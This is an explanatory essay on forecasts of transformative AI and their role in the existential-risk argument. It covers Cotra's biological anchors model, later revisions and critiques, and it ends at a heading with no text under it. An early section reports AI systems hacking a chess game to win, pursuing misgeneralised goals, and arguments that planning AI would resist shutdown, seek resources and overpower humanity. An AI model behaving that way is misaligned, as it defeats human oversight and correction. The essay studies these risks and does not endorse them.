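# Forecasts of transformative AI and the case for existential risk: Cotra, Shulman, Metaculus and the evidence behind them

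## What is being forecast, and where does it enter the case for existential risk?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive run from the next year or two to beyond the end of the century. The argument that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity usually starts from these estimates. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI able to do research and earn money would pay for more chips and better software, and so for more AI. Metaculus is a public website that combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate.

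People tend to start the case for existential risk by saying, loosely, that there will soon be vast numbers of AIs smarter than humans. That statement contains four claims.

- Existence: somebody will build AI systems of the relevant kind.
- Quality: those systems will surpass people, at some set of tasks that the speaker ought to name.
- Number: a great many of them will run at once.
- Date: this will happen by some stated year.

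The four can vary independently. Quality could be very high with only one system, if that system were a superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), and much lower across a hundred million copies of an AI that matches a competent office worker. Either could arrive in 2029 or in 2090. The evidence differs too, since a high score on a science exam bears on quality and the output of chip factories bears mostly on number.

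### The argument that the forecasts feed

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Besides extinction, he lists three other classes of existential risk, in which humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. A world in which everyone survives but AI systems hold all the power forever can therefore qualify.

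The case that AI poses such a risk is roughly that companies will build highly capable AI systems, and some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. Together, those systems would be able to overpower humanity, and would do so.

Most of the dispute is about the goals. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and that training can go wrong in two ways. A system can follow an instruction literally but not as intended. Some models that researchers told to win at chess, for example, hacked the game to declare checkmate. A system can also learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In one video game, an AI that had always found a coin along its route kept veering towards the coin after researchers moved it.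 The profile also argues that a system capable of long-term planning would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, himself lists several real objections to this step. Many valuable tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, don't seem to require an AI that makes plans about the wider world, and specialised systems may need planning even less. He also finds the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species, suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution and people will control much of how they build AI. He still put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to above 10%.

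Carlsmith's report uses the forecasts to support the first of its six premises, that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. In less than a page, he cites Cotra's model, Metaculus and a survey of experts, and settles on a probability of about 65%. Forecasts of when AI will arrive don't support the other five premises, which cover incentives, the difficulty of getting the AI's goals right, deployment, the scale of the damage, and whether disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe.

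The forecast is therefore a crux for only some readers, meaning that changing their minds about it would change their conclusion about existential risk. One example is a reader who thinks machines will not match human scientists this century. A reader who expects powerful AI by 2035, and expects it to do what its developers intend, would reach much the same conclusion if the date moved by ten years in either direction.

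### What each part contributes

The argument requires that such AI exist, and the forecasters mostly accept that it will. Its quality needs to be specified more carefully, because chess programs beat every human player without being dangerous. Carlsmith therefore specifies AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy and persuasion. He deliberately set this threshold below superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though each forecaster defines it differently). He admits that it includes some systems that would not be very threatening.

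The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, uses a much higher threshold. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) concerns AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. The minimum it describes is equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although MIRI concedes that slow experiments would hold them back. With AI this capable, the number of systems would hardly matter.

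The number of AI systems matters when each one is only modestly capable. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He worries that such systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources, because whoever trained the first one could soon run several hundred million copies. 80,000 Hours treats a single superintelligence, many copies of one system, and a coalition of different systems as separate ways AI could defeat humanity.

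Quality and number can therefore partly substitute for each other. The loose claim includes both, which is more than the risk argument needs, so showing that one of them will fail doesn't rule out the risk. But number helps the AI side only if the systems coordinate. Copies of one model come out of the same training and might share the same hidden aim, while systems from rival firms might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help people if all the AIs have goals unlike ours and prefer to work together. That seems right, but it depends heavily on that condition, and projections of computing power are no evidence of whether it will hold.

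The argument depends least on the date. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on any particular period, and that he chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Timing still matters indirectly, because MIRI's prediction of extinction applies to superintelligence that researchers build with something like today's understanding. If superintelligence takes until 2070, researchers will have had another four decades to improve that understanding.

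### Three uses of a forecast

A forecast can serve as a premise, as a measure of urgency, or as a description of what to prepare for. How good it has to be depends on which of these uses it is put to.

As a premise in the case for existential risk, a forecast only has to show that transformative AI will probably arrive within a period worth caring about. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard's warning to the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could warn that the weapons were coming, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The distinction between knowing that something is coming and knowing when is sound, but the comparison makes AI forecasting look a little better grounded than it is, because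 Szilard could point to a known physical process and nobody has an equally firm account of what is still missing from AI.

Metaculus forecasts on the same page show that the urgency can change a lot while the premise stays the same. In 2021, forecasters expected the first general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Over those two years, the time somebody could plan on for a research programme fell from 28 years to ten, but somebody who needed only the premise had no reason to change anything.

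How urgently to act depends more on the chance that transformative AI arrives soon than on the median forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, but he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. He argues that a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. Ord also argues that slower projects can still be worth starting. If a project takes five years to produce results, a one in five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only about a fifth, so a new research field or institution that would do ten times as much good as a quick project is still the better choice.

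A forecast used as a description has to specify what sort of system is coming and what the world will be like when it arrives. Switching off a server is a plausible response to one misbehaving program, but a much worse one to a workforce of AI copies that the economy already depends on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It lists problems that would follow even if the AI did as it was told, including new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the legal status of digital minds. The description also depends on the date. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leaders and technologies will be much the same as today, whereas by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a public with much firmer opinions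 about AI.

### How to read a forecast

A full forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all the possible dates, with some left for "never". A single year leaves out most of this information. Here is an invented example, as somebody might state it at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
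|---|---|
| 2028 | 6% |
| 2030 | 15% |
| 2032 | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2058 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The median is 2040, meaning that the forecaster thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. The middle 50% range, from 2032 to 2058, leaves out the earliest and latest quarters of the probability. The forecaster also gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, slightly less than the chance of rolling a six. The two figures are consistent, so one newspaper could report "experts expect AI in 2040" and another "AI could transform the world within four years" from the same table.

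In the invented case, the most likely single year, or mode, falls around 2031 or 2032, well before the median, because the later probability is spread thinly over many decades. Real forecasts have this shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reported in March 2026 that Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

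In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and other newspapers had mixed up these numbers by comparing the group's old most likely year, 2027, with the output of a newer model run on median settings. The gap between those two figures doesn't measure how much the group's forecast changed. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved to the end of 2030. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes other common mistakes, such as forecasting what "could" happen instead of what will, and using the same word for very different events.

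A conditional forecast gives the chance of something if something else is true. Suppose that 2030 ends without transformative AI. The forecaster in the table had put 85% of the probability on later dates, including 35% on 2031 to 2040. The chance of arrival by 2040, given none by 2030, is therefore 35/85, or about 41%. The median is now in the mid-2040s, around five years later than before, although the forecaster has learned only that the early dates were wrong. A forecast date that keeps moving a little later is therefore not by itself a sign of bad forecasting. Some published forecasts are also conditional. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* summarises a 2021 analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it yet. Each of Carlsmith's later premises is likewise conditional on the earlier ones.

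### Training, running and effective compute

Many of these forecasts are based on amounts of computing. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using a huge amount of data, until the model performs well. Running the model means using the adjusted numbers to calculate an output from a new input. Training takes far more computing than running the model once.

The computation for both training and running a system is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In the worked example in Cold Takes, which adapts Cotra's figures, a human-level system takes about 10³⁰ FLOP to train and about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. The very large counts of copies come from this calculation, since the same computation could run some 300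 million copies for one year.

Counting operations alone misses much of the progress in AI, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by this gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the raw computing used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these raise effective compute more than tenfold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a useful assistant, with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which four years earlier could barely write coherent text.

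A forecast based on effective compute also needs an estimate of how much a given ability requires. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its model derives this from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete. The trend sets the effective compute required for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Cotra had no such trend to work from in 2020 and based her estimate of the required compute on biology.

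## How does Ajeya Cotra's model turn computing power into a date?

Nobody knows how to work out directly when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when an AI project could first afford the computing power to train it. Her calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a very wide probability distribution.
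2. Reduce that requirement year by year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how many FLOP the largest training run could buy each year, given chip prices and budgets.
4. For each year, read off the probability that the affordable amount has caught up with the requirement.

A forecaster can extend past trends in algorithms, prices and budgets, but the 2020 requirement has no such trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on this requirement. Her distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She released the report as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the estimates were still "very much in flux".

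### The system at the end of the calculation

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. For her calculation, she assumes that many copies of a single trained model would have this effect.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra compared that model to a "virtual human" who could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker. She thinks this would be sufficient but not quite necessary. The real system might be better than people at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable overall.

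The AI model could produce so much growth either through copies that take over a wide range of jobs, or as an "automated scientist/engineer" that does the hardest parts of research and so brings forward other powerful technologies. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* concentrates on research, and uses the name PASTA for AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

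Cotra's model doesn't require superintelligence, because its target is AI of roughly human ability. Of the four claims in the loose statement about vast numbers of AIs smarter than humans, the model mainly addresses whether the AIs will exist and when. The large number comes from copying them.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra uses six biological anchors to estimate the requirement. Three of them, which carry most of the weight, are for a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain. They share one formula:

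**Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ**

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second, meaning the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- K × Pᵅ is the number of examples the model needs. Larger models need more, and Cotra's reading of theory and past results gives values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.
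- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each example lasts.

F starts from Carlsmith's separate study of the brain's computing power. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith counts each firing as one to ten FLOP, so the central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Much more computation could happen inside the neurons, but synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the processing inside each neuron would have to take over a thousand times as many FLOP as the processing at each synapse to dominate the total.

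Cotra then multiplies by ten, to 10¹⁶. A transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be perhaps a hundred times worse than evolution's. In her examples, cameras are bulkier than eyes and have fewer megapixels, but solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves and are worse only because they are far more expensive to make.

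Cotra estimates P, the number of parameters, from the neural networks of 2020. Each parameter in those networks is typically used in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. To match human speech, reading and reactions, a model would need to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centres her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

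With a medium horizon, H has a median of 8.8 subjective hours, or about 32,000 seconds. The central values give this calculation:

- Raising 3 × 10¹⁴ to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.
- At 32,000 seconds each, they amount to 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, or some 650 billion years of practice.
- At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

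The median in Cotra's report is lower, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because she combines whole distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying their central values. The difference is about sevenfold, which is small on this scale. Either figure is over a hundred billion times the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system whose training run used the most computation of any in 2019. Karnofsky put the cost of a run of this size in 2021 at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

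### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how long a system must act before it learns whether it did well. (METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a model can complete.) A model that predicts the next word learns immediately whether it was right. One that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and one that attempts a hard maths problem might work for an hour before checking its answer. In evolution, the result arrives only when an animal reproduces or dies without reproducing.

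The computing power needed for training is proportional to this length, and Cotra considered lengths from one second to several years plausible. She called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

In the argument for a long horizon, a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, because nobody could put every job or future scientific problem into its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection did this for animals, and each comparison between learners took a generation, often months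 or years.

Meta-learning hadn't worked very well by 2020. Cotra responds to this possible objection by estimating the computation needed to train a model that masters an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million. Nobody had spent that much on training a model to play video games, so the failures were compatible with her formula, but the estimate isn't evidence that the formula is right.

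There are also several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that usually leads to a good outcome, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before a dentist could confirm the benefit. They can also split a long task into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that learns to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay can then write a whole essay by repeating the step. Sometimes the long-term part of a skill matters less than it seems. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last around 20 minutes, because its combat was so good that it didn't need excellent strategy.

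The effective horizon depends heavily on how far these shortcuts go. In one of Cotra's toy calculations, a fixed share of the training examples can be one second long, the same share of the remainder can be ten seconds long, and so on, up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had a way to measure the share, and Cotra found that different intuitions about mixed horizons drove much of the disagreement among the people she talked to.

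She therefore split the range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand. The short band runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium band from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long band from about 12 days to 32 years. She thinks the medium band is the most likely, because the shortcuts could plausibly reduce a natural horizon of months by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but a reduction by a factor of nearly a million looks harder.

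### The other anchors and the weights

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training will take about as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand to get 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects.

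The lifetime anchor puts a lot of probability on amounts of computation that companies could already afford. If training a transformative model took only a few million dollars, somebody would probably have done it already. Cotra therefore rules out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and discounts amounts up to 10²⁷, which raises the anchor's median to 10²⁸. She applies the same correction to every anchor, but it affects the others much less.

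The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Cotra assumes the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at any time, for about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expects people to need less computation than this, because evolution's populations were much larger than an efficient search would require and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

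The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F but sets P at 750 million, one parameter for each byte in human DNA. The rationale is that researchers might find a compact way to specify a large network, as evolution found compact genomes that build large brains. Its horizon is long, from one to 32 years, because researchers would be looking for the kind of learning ability that evolution selected over generations. Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design a network with so few parameters for so much computation. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon.

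| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

These figures come from the report's text. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and some of its medians differ by a factor of ten. Some other summaries list fewer anchors, usually because they combine the three neural-network ones.

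Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She told Filan that this was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that most of her critics objected to the weights and hardly any to the details of a particular anchor. When she tried giving all six anchors equal weight, the median hardly moved, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a lot. This is a problem because Open Philanthropy most wanted to know the near-term probability. It had been assuming at least a 10% chance by 2036.

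### From the requirement to a year

For the remaining steps, Cotra assumed three trends, which Epoch AI summarises.

- Chip prices: the cost of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending: from 2025, the budget of the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra based this limit on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
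- Algorithms: the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. This is slower than in the study she relied on most, which found a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2018.

(Superforecasters later gave their own values for some of these inputs, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compiles, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute.)

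A simplified calculation using only the medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends produce a date. In it, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which Cotra called optimistic, and the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, as she assumed. The training requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and halves every 2.5 years.

| | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Largest budget | $32 billion | about $400 billion |
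| Largest affordable run (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Requirement (FLOP) | 5 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2035 the required computation is still more than 2,000 times what developers can afford for the largest training run. By 2045 the largest run slightly exceeds the requirement, even though its budget has reached the 1% limit. That budget of $400 billion assumes that the American economy grows by about 3% a year. After 2045, only cheaper chips and better algorithms make much difference, and together they gain about a factor of four every 2.5 years. The sevenfold discrepancy in the worked example above therefore shifts the date by three or four years.

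The full model does this with the whole distribution, adding up for each year the probability that the largest affordable run would be enough. The three anchors in the table that need the least computing power have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor adds another 15%, bringing the total to 50%. This sum is approximate because the distributions overlap, but it shows why the overall median falls so close to the date for medium horizons. Somebody who is confident that minutes of feedback are enough, or that years are necessary, should expect a very different date.

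According to Epoch AI, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052. Based on the model, Cotra gave her own median as 2050, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky's "~50%" by 2055 is a looser statement of the same result.

The probability cannot go above 90%, because Cotra assumes that nobody will build transformative AI this century if all the anchors are too low. She calls that assumption somewhat conservative.

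### Why the requirement isn't a blueprint

Cotra models a single training run because she can estimate its cost. She doesn't predict that the economy will take off once a company finishes training one gigantic model. Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors*, his discussion of her report, that she thinks it may be more likely that many interacting AI projects will transform the world together, as many technologies did in the Industrial Revolution.

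That price is evidence about the date because it measures how much brute force might be enough. Transformative AI could come sooner if researchers find a cleverer method or if a collection of specialised systems does the job, so the estimate can be read as a rough upper limit. But it could also come later, because a company that can pay for the computation may still lack the data or the training environments, and somebody has to design a task that a model can practise trillions of times. Cotra therefore treats the result as a central estimate. She thinks the model gives too high a probability for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low a probability for the distant future, when researchers will probably have found other routes.

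This makes the framework more flexible than its biological inputs suggest. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that even someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can use it, by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with one for data gathering. That seems right, but it also means that the date depends almost entirely on the inputs.

### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

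Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks the biological inputs contain almost no information. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other will need. He also points to the failure of earlier forecasts based on brains. Cotra acknowledges that Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others compared computers with brains decades earlier, and that their forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. She thinks they went wrong by counting the computation needed to run a brain-sized program and underestimating the computation needed to find it.

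Yudkowsky sees this as one more patch on a method that doesn't work. In Alexander's imagined dialogue, a defender of the report says that Cotra's method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too. The Yudkowsky character answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away, and that it will be no more informative than this one. If the defender is right, the forecast date doesn't simply recede as time passes, but it could still be wrong.

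Cotra's own figures support the objection's premise. By her count, AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, while good human players train for a few years. Yet its entire training used less computation than animals' nervous systems performed in one second of evolution, and AlphaStar can do far more than the first jellyfish. Machine learning therefore looks thousands of times less efficient than a person but vastly more efficient than natural selection, so no single exchange rate between biological and artificial computation fits both comparisons.

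The lifetime and evolution anchors depend directly on the exchange rate, but they have only 15% of the weight. The neural-network anchors use biology mainly for the size of the model, and experience with machine learning for the rest. An error in size still counts roughly twice, because a bigger model does more computation per second and also needs more examples. If the right size were a thousand times smaller than Cotra's, the computing requirement would fall by a factor of about a million. Under the simplified trends above, that would move the medium-horizon date about 15 years earlier. A model a thousand times larger would move it more than 20 years later. So Yudkowsky's objection, if correct, makes the median close to useless for planning, but it doesn't by itself move the arrival of transformative AI beyond this century.

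Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions that the report explicitly doesn't make about how people will build transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised but still finds the method useful, because his argument needs only a rough limit on timelines. He argues that AI developers will probably be able to afford some of the report's most extravagant amounts of computation this century, and that it would be surprising if so much brute force weren't enough to build transformative AI.

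This argument is a good defence of a high probability of transformative AI by 2100, but a much weaker defence of 2050 as a median, because it only limits how late AI is likely to arrive. Yudkowsky can accept that limit and still expect AI sooner. The limit also assumes that training by trial and error would produce the necessary abilities at an affordable scale, which biology can't establish. Cotra gives about an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or something requiring less computation would work with 2020 methods, though she could see how somebody might defend a figure nearer a third.

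People who reject the limit usually say that such systems only recognise patterns and never truly understand anything. Karnofsky doubts that pattern recognition and understanding are deeply different, and complains that those who insist they are haven't been able to say in advance which tasks would be hard for AI. He also points out that, for their objection to hold, the missing breakthrough would have to stay out of reach for decades while the money and talent going into the search keep growing.

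## Why did Cotra's model put the date so late?

Cotra's model put the date so late mostly because it assumed slow growth in effective compute, about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that it has been growing more than tenfold a year. Her median of 2050 could still turn out to be right, but people who put newer numbers into her framework now get dates closer to 2030.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

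In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability of arrival by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%.

The most important change was to the system Cotra had in mind. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then help build everything else. For example, if people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

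This lower bar also made a short effective horizon more plausible. An AI that writes machine-learning code might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, because developers can train it on a huge amount of existing code and then give it similar work. Cotra therefore put more weight on the possibility that something like GPT-3, scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, would be enough.

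She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation in 2020, when a dollar bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. At her growth rates, this correction brings the date forward by less than three years.

None of these changes involved a new measurement of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected research to speed up as AI attracted investment and took over some of the work. But a reader of the two-year update had to ask whether she still assumed algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, when the main study she relied on had found that they took 16 months.

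### Davidson's model and Crox's review

Unlike Cotra's calculation, Tom Davidson's 2023 model explicitly includes the research feedback through which weaker AI systems speed up the arrival of transformative AI. AI gradually takes over more tasks, including some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and the prospect of profit draws in more money. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises the result as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

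According to Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He doesn't think the feedback explains why forecasts have since moved even earlier, because in his view AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

He relies instead on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, and reports that the model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch's numbers. But in Crox's own account, Epoch's data raised the model's growth rate for effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, and that change alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

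The rest of the shift came from a much lower training requirement. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so the share of tasks AI can already automate determines how much more compute full automation requires. This reasoning lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028, and Crox's average over a range of assumptions was 2030.

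So the measured growth rates explain only about half of the shift. The other half depends on the 2.5%, which Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

### Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much each growth rate matters. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and her medium-horizon anchor requires a few times 10³⁴, a gap that Alexander rounds to twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* every year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

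Cotra's assumptions imply that budgets grow about 1.4-fold a year and that chip prices and algorithms each improve about 1.3-fold a year. She ignored the length of training runs, although companies can also get more computation by running them longer. Epoch's figure for physical computing includes bigger budgets, cheaper chips and longer runs.

| Inputs | Physical computing, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Gap closes |
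|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2052 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2036 |
| Only physical computing corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

(The last total was calculated from unrounded factors.) Crox's figure of about 12 is slightly higher because he assumes physical computing is growing four- to fivefold a year. Using his figure brings the date forward by less than a year.

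Alexander thinks the estimate of algorithmic progress was the decisive error, and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close. The table only partly supports him, because that correction moves the date by 16 years, only two more than correcting the estimate for physical computing, which moves it by 14.

He also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. This looks like a slip, since 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computing alone. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the gap would close in about 2042, a decade earlier than with Cotra's inputs. Crox also gives only 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model.

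On the main point, though, Alexander is closer to the truth than the table suggests, because the table understates how fast Cotra expected physical computing to grow before 2025. Her budgets double every two years only from 2025. Before that, she expected a rapid jump to a $1 billion training run, which at her prices would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Growth at Epoch's rate from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 gives only about 6 × 10²⁵ by 2025. So she didn't underestimate physical computing over those five years, and may have slightly overestimated it. Her forecast grows more slowly after 2025, but Epoch's trend might not hold then either. Crox expected it to last only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to continue it.

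But correcting only the speed of algorithmic progress wouldn't have been enough. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms could reduce the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of a thousand at most. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would reach that limit by 2026. The other nine orders of magnitude would have to come from physical computing, which would take until about 2055 if it grew 1.8-fold a year. The date of 2032 in the table requires algorithms to become several hundred thousand times more efficient, so anyone who accepts it has to reject Cotra's limit as well as her growth rate.

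### Why the estimate for algorithms was low

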